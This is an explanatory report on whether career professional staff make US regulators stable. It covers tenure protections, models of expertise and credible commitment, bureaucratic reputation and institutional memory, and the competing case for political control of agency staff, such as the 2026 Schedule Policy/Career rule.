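# Do Career Professional Staff Make Regulators Stable? The Evidence and Its Bearing on Frontier AI Oversight

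## What career staff, political appointees and institutionalisation are

A regulator is a public body that makes or enforces rules for private firms. In the United States, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the stock markets, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution. Career staff are full-time officials who are hired for their competence and stay when the government or the agency's leaders change. Political appointees are chosen by elected leaders or those leaders' appointees, and usually leave when they do.

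Many people believe that a regulator becomes a lasting institution when career staff do its work. Others think that elected leaders should control the staff more firmly. A third group holds that a regulator lasts because of its legal powers, its money and the mix of people in it. The disagreement is partly about words. "Career", "institution" and "stable" each have several meanings, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one meaning for evidence about another.

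The United States is the best-documented case, but it has unusually many political appointees. The political scientist David Lewis (2024) puts the number at about 4,000. Other developed democracies have between a few dozen and a few hundred.

### The layers of a regulator

*The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, by the economists Johnson and Libecap (1994), sorts federal employees into three layers. Appointed heads set policy, and the president can remove them. Senior career officials help manage the agency but are not strictly answerable to the president. Rank-and-file career employees do the daily work, which in a regulator means inspecting plants, testing samples, reading company filings and taking cases to court. In a short talk, *Civil Servants and Power at Administrative Agencies*, the law professor Christopher Walker describes career staff as powering the agency while its appointed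 head steers it, since the head has the last word on most decisions.

*The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, by the Partnership for Public Service, counts 2,035,344 federal employees in January 2026, so the 4,000 appointees are about one in 500. The president nominates the most senior appointees, about 1,340 by Lewis's count, and the Senate confirms them. Because both must agree, key posts of this kind are vacant 20 to 25 per cent of the time. The rest need no Senate vote. They include political members of the senior management corps and "Schedule C" staff, who serve as chiefs of staff, policy advisers and confidential assistants. The White House personnel office selects them with little or no independent vetting, according to the Partnership's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. The Partnership is a non-profit organisation that wants fewer appointees, though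 its counts come from government data. The president can dismiss nearly all appointees at will, but Lewis notes that a small number have fixed terms and that the president can remove them only on stated grounds.

Senior career managers belong to the Senior Executive Service, which had 6,647 members in April 2026, most of them career officials. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes how they are selected. A board inside the agency reviews the qualifications of every eligible candidate and recommends one. A second board, under the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department, then checks the choice. The new executive normally serves a year on probation. Political appointees may hold no more than 10 per cent of these posts across the government and 25 per cent in any one agency. About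 half the posts are "career reserved", meaning that only a career official may fill them. OPM's 1980 criteria for reserving a post include audit and inspection, law enforcement, investigation and adjudication, which roughly describe a regulator's work.

Career executives are well protected against losing a government job, but much less so against losing a particular post. An agency can remove one for poor performance, for misconduct or neglect of duty, or because it has abolished the post. It must generally give 30 days' notice, and a new agency head must wait 120 days before removing anyone for poor performance. An executive removed for poor performance has a right to a lower civil service job. One removed for misconduct has no such right but can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. Instead of removing an executive, the agency head can move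 them to another post on 15 days' notice, or 60 if the post is beyond commuting distance. An executive who refuses the move can be removed.

The inspectors, scientists and lawyers below them are hired through merit procedures that Lewis describes as lengthy. Dismissing these staff is slow and difficult, and Walker says it is allowed only for cause or for inefficiency. Recruits on probation lack the full protection, and the second Trump administration has created a job category, Schedule Policy/Career, that would remove it from many established staff in policy roles.

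### How long each group stays

Good current figures for a typical appointee's term are scarce. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Agencies in Transition* (2009) gave an average of 3.3 years for Senate-confirmed appointees, and 2.8 years in a single post at the executive departments. Lewis more recently estimated that appointed leaders expect to serve two to three years at most.

The Partnership for Public Service's *Quiet Chaos* finds that 27 Senate-confirmed officials left the Cabinet departments in the first 18 months of the second Trump administration, after an average of eight months in post. None of those who joined and left in that period could have served more than 18 months, so the average describes only early leavers. The count also excludes bodies outside the Cabinet departments, such as the SEC and the EPA. The Partnership's *Quick exits* finds that 934 appointees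 who needed no Senate vote left over the same period, 24.6 per cent of those who had joined. Of those who left, 44.9 per cent had served less than a year. The departure rate at the same stage was 18.4 per cent under President Biden and 20.4 per cent under President Obama, so short stays predate this administration but have become more common.

Career executives stay far longer. The Partnership for Public Service's *Senior Executive Service Trends Over 25 Years* shows that 13.9 per cent of them had 25 to 29 years of federal service in 2022, and 13.3 per cent had 35 or more. Of those who leave in a given year, 65 to 75 per cent are retiring. The length-of-service figures count time anywhere in the federal government, including the years before promotion. All these figures predate the departures of 2025, which cut the number of career executives from 8,127 to 5,837 by January 2026.

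Across the federal workforce, the difference in tenure between career staff and appointees is smaller than the word "career" suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025) reports a federal median of 6.5 years in January 2024, compared with 3.5 in the private sector. Part of that gap reflects age, since government workers are older. The federal median is also not directly comparable with an appointee's two or three years, because it measures how long people had served so far, and most of them had not finished. Still, half of federal workers had been with their employer for less than 6.5 years, so an agency of career staff may include many newcomers.

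### Five features in one phrase

The phrase "career professional staff" bundles together five features of a job:

- Merit selection: the agency hires by tested competence and not by political loyalty.
- Tenure protection: the law allows dismissal only for stated causes and by a set procedure. The opposite is at-will employment, which the employer can end without showing cause.
- Full-time work: the official has no other main job, unlike, say, a professor who sits on an advisory panel.
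- Long service: the official stays for many years.
- Professional training: the official has mastered a discipline such as law, accounting or toxicology, with standards that hold outside the agency.

A person can have some of these features without the others. A recruit on probation has passed merit selection but has little tenure protection. A commissioner with a fixed term may have tenure protection without having gone through merit selection. The Senior Executive Service can appoint specialists who work full time and may be highly trained, but only for terms of up to three years. An executive with 30 years in government may be new to the regulator, because Congress meant senior executives to move between agencies and learn from each.

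The features may also work in different ways. Johnson and Libecap describe scholarship in which professional training makes officials loyal to their discipline, which shields them from politicians. Tenure protection makes it harder to punish an official who gives unwelcome advice.

Researchers often measure only one of the five features. Much of the work that Lewis reviews compares programmes run by appointees with those run by career managers, or counts the appointees in an agency. Both methods measure how leaders got their jobs, and capture the other features only to the extent that they correlate with it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures only length of service. Several US states have moved their staff to at-will employment, which ought to show what tenure protection does by itself, but Lewis says researchers know very little about the effects.

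American law also adopted the features in stages. Johnson and Libecap record that in 1883 the federal government had 130,000 employees, most of whom the president could appoint and remove. That year, after poor agency performance and a prominent scandal, Congress passed the Pendleton Act, the first government-wide civil service law. It introduced competitive examinations, at first for only about a tenth of posts, and barred managers from dismissing those staff for refusing to give money or work to a party. A general legal rule that dismissal needs a cause followed only in 1912, so for almost thirty years the United States had merit selection with fairly weak tenure protection.

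Before 1978, agencies filled senior career posts through at least 60 separate personnel systems, and pay seemed to follow seniority more than performance. The Civil Service Reform Act of that year replaced this arrangement with the Senior Executive Service, which Congress hoped would provide steady leadership from one administration to the next. According to Johnson and Libecap, senior managers got performance pay and a larger part in policy in exchange for giving up some of their protection against transfer and removal. The Act also gave presidents more control over senior managers, and President Reagan later used the new rules to replace a number of them with people he expected to be more loyal.

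### Institutionalisation

Institutionalisation is the process by which an organisation gains settled routines, an identity and a value of its own, so that it no longer depends on particular people. This is different from having long-serving staff. The idea has three main sources, which overlap but are not fully consistent.

In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the sociologist Philip Selznick wrote that to institutionalise is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand" (quoted in AcaWiki's *Leadership in administration*). He considered a structure only an organisation, a tool for a purpose, if the people involved would drop it once a more efficient one came along. It becomes an institution when they are attached enough to defend it anyway. Any real agency has both sides, and *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, a later chapter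 on Selznick's ideas, describes them as in continual tension.

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist writing in 1968 about why some states hold together and others do not, defined institutionalisation as the process by which organisations and procedures acquire value and stability. He gave four criteria for judging how far it has gone:

- Adaptability: the organisation has outlived changes in its surroundings, in its leaders and perhaps in its original purpose.
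- Complexity: it has many specialised units and more than one function, so that the loss of one does not sink it.
- Autonomy: it is not merely the instrument of a particular family, party, class or industry.
- Coherence: its members broadly agree on what it is for and how to settle disputes.

In the same year, Nelson Polsby applied the concept to the US House of Representatives. He looked for a clear boundary between members and outsiders, internal complexity, and fixed rules instead of personal favour. He treated leaders' long prior service in the House and falling turnover among members as signs that the boundary had hardened.

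Polsby's approach makes it hard to test whether career staff produce institutions, because if low turnover is part of the measure of institutionalisation, agencies with long-serving staff will look more institutionalised by definition. Huntington's criteria mostly avoid this problem. So does Selznick's criterion, though how much people value an agency is hard to quantify.

Institutionalisation is not always welcome. In its December 2025 *Guidance on Senior Executive Service Reassignments*, OPM criticises executives who, it says, often "become entrenched at a single agency" and put its interests above the nation's. Selznick might have seen the same attachment as what turns an agency into an institution.

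### Four meanings of "stable"

People who call a regulator stable may mean any of four things:

- The agency survives: it keeps its legal existence, its powers and enough money to use them.
- Its policy continues: rules and enforcement stay much the same when its leaders change.
- It keeps its know-how: institutional memory, the knowledge of past cases, methods and mistakes, remains when individuals leave.
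- It resists improper pressure, whether from politicians who want favours outside the law or from the firms it oversees. Regulatory capture is the failure of this resistance, when a regulator comes to serve those firms instead of the public.

An agency can keep its name and statute while losing much of what its staff knew, and this may have happened at the SEC in 2025. The commission survived the year, but its staff fell from 4,866 to 3,992, a loss of 18 per cent, according to Drew DeSilver's (2026) *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office*, published by the Pew Research Center. Headcount is an imperfect guide to lost knowledge, and cuts across the government fell disproportionately on people with less than two years' experience, who had less of it to take with them.

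Policy can shift even if nobody leaves. In Walker's example, a Republican administration may see the SEC's dealings with business quite differently from a Democratic one, and the commission's appointed leadership can change policy accordingly. Career staff who disagree may slow the change. Whether that counts as stability or disobedience depends on whether the new policy is lawful, so continuity of policy and resistance to improper pressure need separate names. A captured regulator could survive for decades with its policy and institutional memory intact while serving the interests that captured it rather than the public.

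## The case that career staff make regulators stable

The case for career staff rests on four mechanisms. Officials who expect to stay have a reason to learn the job. Firms and citizens can plan around rules when politicians cannot easily redirect the people who apply them. Officials known for competence win allies outside the agency. Experienced staff pass on what they know to newcomers. These mechanisms depend on different features of a career job and support different kinds of stability, so one can work in an agency where another fails.

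### Investment in expertise

Much of what a regulator's staff need to know, such as the agency's records system, its procedures and the fine detail of its rules, can take years to learn and has little value to other employers. If officials lose their jobs, or the agency's leaders ignore their advice, that effort is wasted, so officials who foresee this may decide not to learn. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side has to invest first and then depends on the other to make the investment worthwhile.

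Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, use a mathematical model to work out when officials will learn anyway. The model is a game between a legislature and one official over two periods. In each period the official chooses a policy, x, and the outcome is

y = x + ω

where ω stands for everything else that affects the outcome, such as an unforeseen change in the industry. It is zero on average, but its actual value varies. The legislature wants the outcome to be as close to 0 as possible, while an official who cares about policy has a different target. The legislature also sets the official's discretion, D, and the official must choose x between −D and D.

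By putting in effort c, the official can become an expert, who learns the value of ω before choosing. Suppose ω is 5 and the official wants an outcome of 1. An expert with enough discretion chooses x = −4 and gets that outcome. The legislature would have preferred 0, but 1 is much better than the 5 it would get from an official with no discretion. It may therefore accept an expert's bias in return for their knowledge.

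Gailmard and Patty divide officials into "zealots", who care about policy outcomes, and "slackers", who care only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell them apart. After the first period, an official can leave for a job that pays w, more than the government wage r. An official who would rather stay keeps the job with probability p, a measure of job security.

Slackers never learn, because learning costs them effort and brings them nothing, and they leave for better-paid work. Zealots may give up the extra pay if staying gives them more say over policy. As Gailmard and Patty put it, "discretion is a substitute for money, but only for zealots". In slightly simplified notation, a zealot learns when

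(1 − pz)G₁ + p(G₂ − (w − r)) > c

Here z is the share of zealots among possible recruits. G₁ is how much being an expert improves first-period policy in the zealot's view. G₂ is how much better the zealot would find second-period policy if he or she held the post as an expert with wider discretion than if an untrained newcomer held it. The zealot gives up w − r in pay by staying. The term pz accounts for the possibility that a zealot who left might be replaced by another who would also learn the job, which makes staying less valuable.

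Gailmard and Patty assume that expertise is worth the effort of learning if an official can use it for two periods, but not for only one. They then prove that the most effort a zealot will put into learning rises with p. Zealots also need the prospect of discretion, because a secure job in which nobody listens to them gives them no reason to learn. The legislature gives no discretion to officials it expects to stay untrained, some to new recruits who may turn out to be zealots, and at least as much to established experts. It doesn't need to promise this in advance, because once an official is an expert, giving them discretion is in the legislature's own interest.

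A simpler example, with numbers that do not come from Gailmard and Patty, illustrates how security and influence combine. Learning the job takes an official 4 units of effort and yields 2 units of satisfaction for each year served. The first year is certain, and each further year follows with probability p. The expected return is 2 + 2p + 2p² + … = 2/(1 − p).

| Chance of each further year (p) | Expected years served | Return if leaders follow all the advice | Return if leaders ignore 70% of it |
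|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 6 |

At p = 0.4 the return of 3.3 is less than the cost of 4, so nobody learns. At p = 0.8 the return is 10, so officials learn. If leaders then ignore 70 per cent of the advice, the return falls to 3 and officials stop learning, even though their jobs are as safe as before. Very long service can make up for weak influence, as the last row shows, but not for having no influence at all.

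This mechanism supports stability by keeping know-how, but it does not secure neutral advice. Civil service reformers hoped for "neutral competence", meaning experts who would advise without bias and then carry out whatever politicians chose. In Gailmard and Patty's model that never happens, because only people with strong views become experts, and they use their discretion to move policy towards those views. The legislature must choose between biased experts and what Gailmard and Patty, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, call a "regime of clerkship", in which nobody gains expertise or stays. Defenders of career staff rarely mention this result, and it gives their opponents a good reason to want tighter control.

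Even within the model, the mechanism can fail. The legislature gets no experts if jobs are too insecure, if government pay is too far below outside pay, or if learning takes too much effort. It also refuses to grant discretion if officials' views are too far from its own. Learning stops if nearly all recruits are zealots, since each can leave the learning to the next. And where outcomes are easy to predict, expertise is not worth the effort of acquiring it, and a legislature may sensibly prefer clerks.

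The model also has only one legislature, whose aims never change. A real regulator's staff may learn the job under leaders who value their advice and later work for leaders who do not. Tenure then protects their jobs but not their influence, as in the last column of the table, and those who care most about policy have the most reason to leave.

Gailmard and Patty's argument also assumes that skills lose at least part of their value when an official leaves the government, which matters especially for regulators. The labour market already rewards people for acquiring fully portable skills. A securities lawyer may study the SEC's procedures closely even on a short contract, because law firms and banks will later pay for the knowledge. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) model this difference, assuming that agencies cannot offer staff contracts that pay for performance and that leaders cannot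 bind themselves not to meddle. They find that well-designed wages and promotion standards can partly solve both problems, but that agencies whose staff gain marketable expertise need quite different personnel policies from agencies whose staff do not. Where expertise is marketable, keeping staff may be harder than getting them to learn.

Both models show that the argument is logically consistent. Its practical importance depends on how real officials behave, which cannot be determined by proof.

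### Credible commitment

Firms have a hold-up problem of their own. A company that builds a plant to suit today's pollution limits cannot get its money back if the next government changes them. Suppose a plant costs 100 and will earn 130 if the rules stay the same but only 80 if they change. The company breaks even on average if the chance of the rules staying the same is 40 per cent, and it will not build if the chance is lower. The government may sincerely promise to leave the rules alone, but the company knows that the government may win votes by changing them once the plant is built. A commitment is credible when breaking it would be difficult for, or harmful to, the person who made it.

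Miller and Whitford (2016), in *Above Politics*, argue that bureaucracies can help governments make such commitments. They argue that economic development needs secure contracts and stable property rights. Ordinary majority politics often undermines both, because politicians keep bargaining over who gets what and over monetary policy, and the bargains do not last. Officials can provide stability only if they are insulated from this bargaining, and in Miller and Whitford's account, stalemate between the separate branches of government insulates them. When a president and a legislature disagree, neither can easily give an agency new orders, so its officials have room to keep applying the existing rules.

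This leaves the worry of what officials will do with their freedom. Miller and Whitford offer two answers. One is a long-term working relationship in which subordinates put in more effort in exchange for autonomy. The other, which they find more compelling, is professionalism. Trained accountants and engineers belong to professions whose norms and culture guide their work even when no politician is watching, and also tend to reduce corruption. The book's chapter *Professionalism and Credible Commitment* opens by observing that professionals are hard to control but fairly easy to predict. This combination is useful to a company deciding whether to invest.

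Predictability also eases an apparent conflict with Gailmard and Patty's result. Firms might doubt that staff will apply the rules fairly if the only experts are zealots, but a firm can plan around an official whose views it dislikes, as long as those views are known and steady. It would rather deal with a consistently strict inspector than with one whose strictness depends on the last election. This is a fairly limited kind of trust, and it does not help a firm that expects to lose under any inspector the agency is likely to employ.

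The savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s is an example of the pressure Miller and Whitford have in mind. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated savings and loans, which took deposits and mostly made mortgages. As these lenders failed in unprecedented numbers, the board needed Congress to refill the fund that insured their deposits. *Above Politics* recounts how Jim Wright, the Speaker of the House, demanded that the board's chairman, Gray, force lenders to restructure a bankrupt borrower's debts on favourable terms. Gray gave in, and Wright let the funding bill come to a vote. Senators had the same power over the board's money.

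The episode shows how political interference can override a regulator's judgement, but it is weak evidence for career protections in particular. Wright pressured Gray, the board's appointed chairman, by holding up money. Tenure protection for the board's examiners would not have given Gray more funds or a better way to refuse.

The commitment mechanism supports continuity of policy and resistance to improper political pressure. It depends mainly on tenure protection and professional training, and hardly at all on how long any one official has served. It also assumes that career staff make the decisions, but appointed heads have final authority over most of them, as Walker pointed out. A firm therefore has to consider how much authority the head has left to staff and how easily the head could take it back. If career staff conduct every investigation but an appointee approves every settlement,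 the agency can make only a partial commitment.

Stalemate does not last forever either. If one party controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, it can rewrite the statute, and staff who apply the law faithfully will apply the new version. Career staffing may slow such changes or make them more orderly, but keeping the same inspectors will do little to reassure a firm that fears new legislation.

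A regulator can also be credibly committed to the wrong policy. *Above Politics* discusses the US government's antitrust suit against IBM, which lasted 13 years. By the end, the industry was moving from mainframes to personal computers, and the suit may have made it harder for IBM to compete in the new market. Many economists argued that the costs, including IBM's legal expenses, greatly exceeded any benefit from preventing monopoly prices. The independence of career lawyers was not entirely to blame, since the Justice Department's appointed leaders could have dropped the case. Still, the qualities that help professionals resist corrupt pressure also make it hard to redirect them when there is a good reason to change course. The problem is worse in industries that change quickly, where the public may need new rules even if firms want steady ones.

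### Reputation and outside allies

Officials can gain independence without any legal protection if politicians would lose too much by attacking them. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) develops this idea from the history of the US Agriculture, Post Office and Interior departments between the Civil War and the late 1920s. He drew on more than 50,000 pages of primary sources and data on more than 7,000 civil servants. He calls officials autonomous when they do what they think best and politicians defer to them despite preferring something else.

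Officials in his account usually began with a small experimental programme. If it worked, they gained skill and some local supporters. They then publicised the results and built ties with groups that had little else in common, such as farmers, scientists, women's clubs and business associations. Once enough of these groups backed the agency, politicians who opposed it risked angering a wide range of voters, and many gave way. The officials used the new authority to start further programmes, and the process could repeat.

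Two conditions had to hold. The agency had to offer something that politicians could not easily find elsewhere. It also had to draw supporters from different parties, classes and industries, because an agency that relied on only one would gain and lose power with it.

Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, met both conditions. He wanted his bureau to take over the national forest reserves from the Interior Department. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, soon to be Speaker of the House, had attacked the bureau as a "cheat and a fraud". By 1905 Pinchot had the backing of the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organisations, the National Board of Trade and even members of the House committee who had earlier voted with Cannon. Congress approved the transfer that year. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the act did not mention, and his opponents in Congress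 could do little to stop him. The campaign for the 1906 food and drug law followed a similar course.

Career staff matter here because alliances of this sort take years to build. Carpenter mainly credits middle-level officials, not the heads of departments. *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, likewise stresses that bureau chiefs often succeeded where Congress was indifferent or hostile. Page's *Bureaucratic autonomy* (2025), a chapter on historians' findings, also looks below the top of the hierarchy to explain how states were built. An appointee who expects to leave within three years has much less time to win over ranchers and scientists, and less reason to try, since a successor will enjoy most of the benefit.

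But Carpenter writes that merit-based hiring and promotion "does not suffice" to free an agency from parties, legislatures and interest groups. The Interior Department had great formal power. It controlled vast public lands and billions of dollars in pensions for Civil War veterans, and its beneficiaries lived in every state. Yet it mostly did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West. Its Reclamation Service wasted the money, and within about ten years Congress had put all the projects under outside review and tight spending controls.

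The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, is even stronger evidence against relying on insulation from politics. The law shielded it from patronage and, in principle, from party control. In 1913 Congress asked it to value the railways' assets and liabilities, and doubled its size for the purpose. Politicians expected the work to take ten years, but even the crudest estimates were not ready until 1933. In 1920 Congress asked it for a national plan to merge railway companies. The Commission took nine years to adopt one, and asked Congress every year from 1926 to 1928 to take the task away. Its staff lacked the organisation and analytical talent to use whatever protection they had.

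The Post Office shows that professional training is not strictly necessary either. Its officials had few scientific or professional credentials, but they won a reputation for efficiency and for protecting families from gambling and pornography. When President Theodore Roosevelt and his allies in Congress tried after 1905 to turn the department's moral policing against their political opponents, postal officials refused. Such autonomy is not always attractive, though, since the same officials ran what Carpenter describes as the most feared moral police agency the country had known.

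A good reputation mainly helps an agency survive, grow and resist politicians. It protects against capture only if the agency's allies are diverse, and not mostly the firms it oversees. Reputation can also belong to a bureau chief rather than to the agency. If supporters lose interest when the chief leaves, the agency has not become an institution in Huntington's or Selznick's sense, however long the chief served.

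It is hard to be sure how much of this history reputation explains, because historians know which agencies won and may credit them with strong reputations after the fact. Carpenter reduces this problem by comparing departments and ruling out other explanations. Agriculture was among the smallest departments, so size cannot account for its success, and the Interior Department had stronger roots in the rural West than its record would suggest. Even so, three departments are a small sample, and far fewer federal agencies competed for public attention in that period. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) applies the idea to public administration more generally, while Legal Planet's post discusses whether bureau chiefs could still do what Pinchot did.

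### Institutional memory and professional norms

Experienced officials know things that are hard to find in the files. A record may show that the agency rejected a company's application eight years ago, but not that the engineers distrusted its test data, or that they considered a simpler rule and found that firms could easily evade it. Newcomers learn this by working on cases alongside people who remember. If the two groups overlap for long enough, the newcomers can later teach others, and the agency keeps the knowledge after everyone who first acquired it has left.

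How much experience an agency keeps depends heavily on its turnover rate. In an agency of constant size where everyone is equally likely to leave, if 10 per cent of staff leave each year, about 59 per cent of those who handled a crisis will still be there after five years and 35 per cent after ten. If 30 per cent leave each year, only 17 per cent will remain after five years and 3 per cent after ten. Teaching newcomers can make up for these losses, but at the higher rate there are far fewer people to teach them, and the newcomers soon leave too.

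Because newcomers often leave first, regulators keep more of their memory than they would if people left at random, as the calculation assumes. But the officials who remember most are also the closest to retirement, and most of the career executives who leave the US government are retiring. A regulator that hired heavily after a crisis may lose most of its memory of that crisis within a few years, when those hires retire three decades later. Average length of service will give little warning, because it can look healthy until the oldest group leaves.

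Staff pass on norms partly in the same way. New staff see which shortcuts their colleagues refuse to take, how they respond to a call from a politician's office, and what happens to people who distort a finding. Hiring also shapes norms. Carpenter found that federal agencies in the period he studied each developed a distinct identity, often because officials recruited through their own networks and so brought in people who already shared their outlook.

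Trained professionals also bring norms they learned elsewhere, so an agency that recruits them might keep high standards even with rapid turnover. Training may therefore do at least as much for integrity as long service does, but long service does more to preserve knowledge of the agency's past cases, which would still be lost when staff leave quickly.

Experienced staff's memory mainly helps an agency keep its know-how. To a lesser extent, it also keeps policy continuous, since people who remember why a rule exists are slower to drop it. Both effects assume that experienced staff have the time and willingness to teach. Staff with a large backlog may lack the time, and those whose jobs are safer because only they understand a system may be unwilling. Planned handovers and good written records, including the reasons for decisions, can preserve some of the same knowledge, even in agencies where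 staff serve only briefly.

Institutional memory is also less useful when new problems differ from past ones. Officials who have seen one kind of failure may watch for it so closely that they miss another, and long experience with an older technology can make them overconfident about a new one. Newcomers can correct these mistakes, but only if the agency hires enough of them and lets them challenge experienced staff.

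Finally, staff pass on bad habits as reliably as good ones. If examiners have gradually come to treat the convenience of the firms they oversee as a reason for leniency, a new examiner will probably learn that this is how the job works. This can happen without bribes or improper orders, and the practice may survive several changes of leadership because no single official is responsible for it.

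## The case for political control of agency staff

Supporters of political control think a regulator has failed if it stays the same whoever wins an election. Voters choose leaders partly to change policy, so a practice that survives successive leaders may be beyond voters' control.

In the moderate form of this view, appointed leaders direct career staff, who keep their tenure protection but must carry out lawful orders. In the strong form, leaders can remove any staff member at will.

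The US government has adopted a middle position. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the regulation behind Schedule Policy/Career, lets the president make "policy-influencing" career jobs at-will, though agencies must still fill them by merit. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* reports OPM's own estimate, which is about one federal employee in 40. Two years earlier, under President Biden, OPM's *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024) strengthened the same protections. The reasons given for the 2026 rule are therefore best read as the case of the administration in office, not the settled view of personnel experts.

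### Democratic accountability

The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and OPM argues that staff hold it only on the president's behalf. It quotes James Madison, who told the first Congress that officials of every grade should depend on the president, and the president on the community. The America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, by the former White House adviser James Sherk, argues that voters who dislike a cabinet secretary can vote against the president who appointed the secretary, but have no such remedy against a career official. Sherk's example is Anthony Fauci, who became head of the government's infectious disease institute in 1984 and served under seven presidents.

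The argument matters only if staff have real discretion, and they do, because federal law contains too many provisions for a president to check how officials apply each one. OPM adds that career staff largely decide which of their colleagues get promoted, so an official can rise without advancing any president's priorities. It also cites the economist William Niskanen, who argued in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their bureau's budget whether or not the public benefits.

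Officials' own opinions matter too. Robert Maranto, a political scientist writing for the Heritage Foundation early in George W. Bush's presidency, observed that agencies attract people who believe in their mission, so staff in regulatory agencies tend to be more liberal than the country and staff in military agencies more conservative. The America First Policy Institute cites a study by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu that found two registered Democrats for every registered Republican in the federal workforce, and three for every one among senior executives. These party registration figures don't measure how officials do their jobs.

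Defenders of career staff reply that voters also elect Congress, which writes the laws that regulators enforce. An inspector who keeps enforcing a pollution law that the president dislikes is still obeying an elected body. Congress also wrote the civil service protections. In *Trump's Schedule F Rule Finalized*, the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan argues that officials should respond to more than the president, and that the new rule gives the president more control than Congress intended in 1978.

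Supporters of control can answer that laws leave many choices open, and that the president should make those choices. This argument is persuasive for general policy, such as which industries to inspect first or how strict a new rule should be. It is much less persuasive for individual cases, because a majority that votes for lighter regulation of banks has not voted to excuse a particular bank.

### Why presidents want control

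Presidents have a practical reason to want responsive staff, because the public judges them on what agencies do. If voters blame a president for a botched disaster response, explaining that the officials in charge were independent does little to help. Lewis reviews research on this incentive that draws on *The Politicized Presidency*, a 1985 essay by the political scientist Terry Moe.

Presidents' behaviour largely fits this account. They place more appointees in agencies whose outlook differs from their own, so Democrats tend to target defence and law enforcement, while Republicans tend to target environmental protection and social welfare. They also place more in agencies that matter to their campaign promises. Lewis reports near-consensus among scholars that large numbers of appointees move policy towards what the president wants. This is among the best-supported claims in the case for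 control.

But voters punish incompetence too. Presidents therefore interfere less with highly technical agencies and with those whose failures would do great damage, such as the Federal Reserve.

The argument has two gaps as a justification for control. First, presidents also use government jobs to reward supporters, and they tend to put these people where poor performance is hard to see. A leader interested only in results would not do this. Second, being judged on results gives a president good reasons to care about failures that would happen soon, but much weaker reasons to care about later ones. For example, a bank regulator that relaxes its supervision may cause a crisis eight years later, when another president is in office to take the blame.

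### Removing poor performers

The claim that agencies struggle to dismiss people rests mostly on data. OPM cites research by the Merit Systems Protection Board in which only 26 per cent of supervisors were confident they could remove someone for poor performance, and 41 per cent for serious misconduct. The Department of Health and Human Services, which has about 90,000 employees, told OPM it had dismissed five tenured career staff for poor performance in fiscal year 2022, four in 2023 and seven in 2024. In an older OPM study cited by the Heritage Foundation, managers' answers implied that between 2.8 and 4.6 per cent of federal employees were poor performers. Even the lower rate would mean about 2,500 poor performers at the department.

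In Maranto's surveys for the Heritage Foundation paper, 83 per cent of career managers agreed that personnel rules made it too difficult to fire people, as did 88 per cent of President Clinton's appointees. Only 45 per cent of the career managers and roughly 26 per cent of the appointees responded, and annoyed managers may have been more likely to reply. Still, the two groups had little reason to exaggerate in the same direction.

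In 2024, an independent investigation of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises banks, found widespread sexual misconduct, some of it by senior executives. According to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), managers moved offenders to other posts instead of dismissing them because they feared being sued. Critics of the rule point out that the investigators listed ten root causes, and OPM accepts that dismissal procedures were not the only one.

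Defenders reply that merit systems already allow dismissal for cause. Former EPA staff told OPM that misconduct is easy to prove and that employees seldom challenge such dismissals successfully, but they conceded that the same is not true of poor performance. Others recommended better training and support for managers. OPM answers that reports have recommended this for decades with little effect.

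Presidents and the Senate could reduce some of the delay in appeals more simply, by filling seats on the Merit Systems Protection Board, without removing anyone's protection. An initial decision on an appeal took 130 days on average in 2024, but appeals to the full Board take much longer, especially when it has too few members to decide cases. It had too few throughout President Trump's first term and for about eight months of his second.

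The data also don't show that poor performance is common. The Heritage Foundation paper, which argues for substantially weakening tenure, says that poor performers are probably no more common in government than in private firms. In the 2024 survey that OPM quotes, 83.4 per cent of federal employees said that their unit produced high-quality work always or most of the time, and 3.2 per cent said it rarely or never did. OPM says its rule does not assume that most staff perform badly.

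It is also unclear whether at-will employment would help. Texas, Georgia, Florida and Tennessee have introduced it for some or all state employees. In several of the surveys Lewis reviews, most respondents said staff had become more responsive to elected officials, but none had a majority who said performance had improved. The surveys have no comparable answers from before the change, so they are weak evidence either way.

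### Resistance and delay

The most contentious claim is that career officials obstruct policies they dislike. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, accepts that most civil servants carry out the law faithfully, but he says in a post quoted by FedScoop that others "resist or slow-walk" the president's policies because they know they will face no consequences.

The fullest collection of cases is Sherk's report for the America First Policy Institute, based on his interviews with appointees from the first Trump administration. Among other things, they told him that:

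- Labor Department staff said a regulation would take about a dozen of them a year, when a competent private lawyer could have drafted it in two or three weeks.
- Lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, cited only the precedents that supported their preferred outcome.
- EPA lawyers failed to mention major cases, so appointees checked public court records to find out what their own agency was arguing.
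- Education Department staff produced unusable drafts of rules on sex discrimination in schools, and appointees had to write most of the text themselves.

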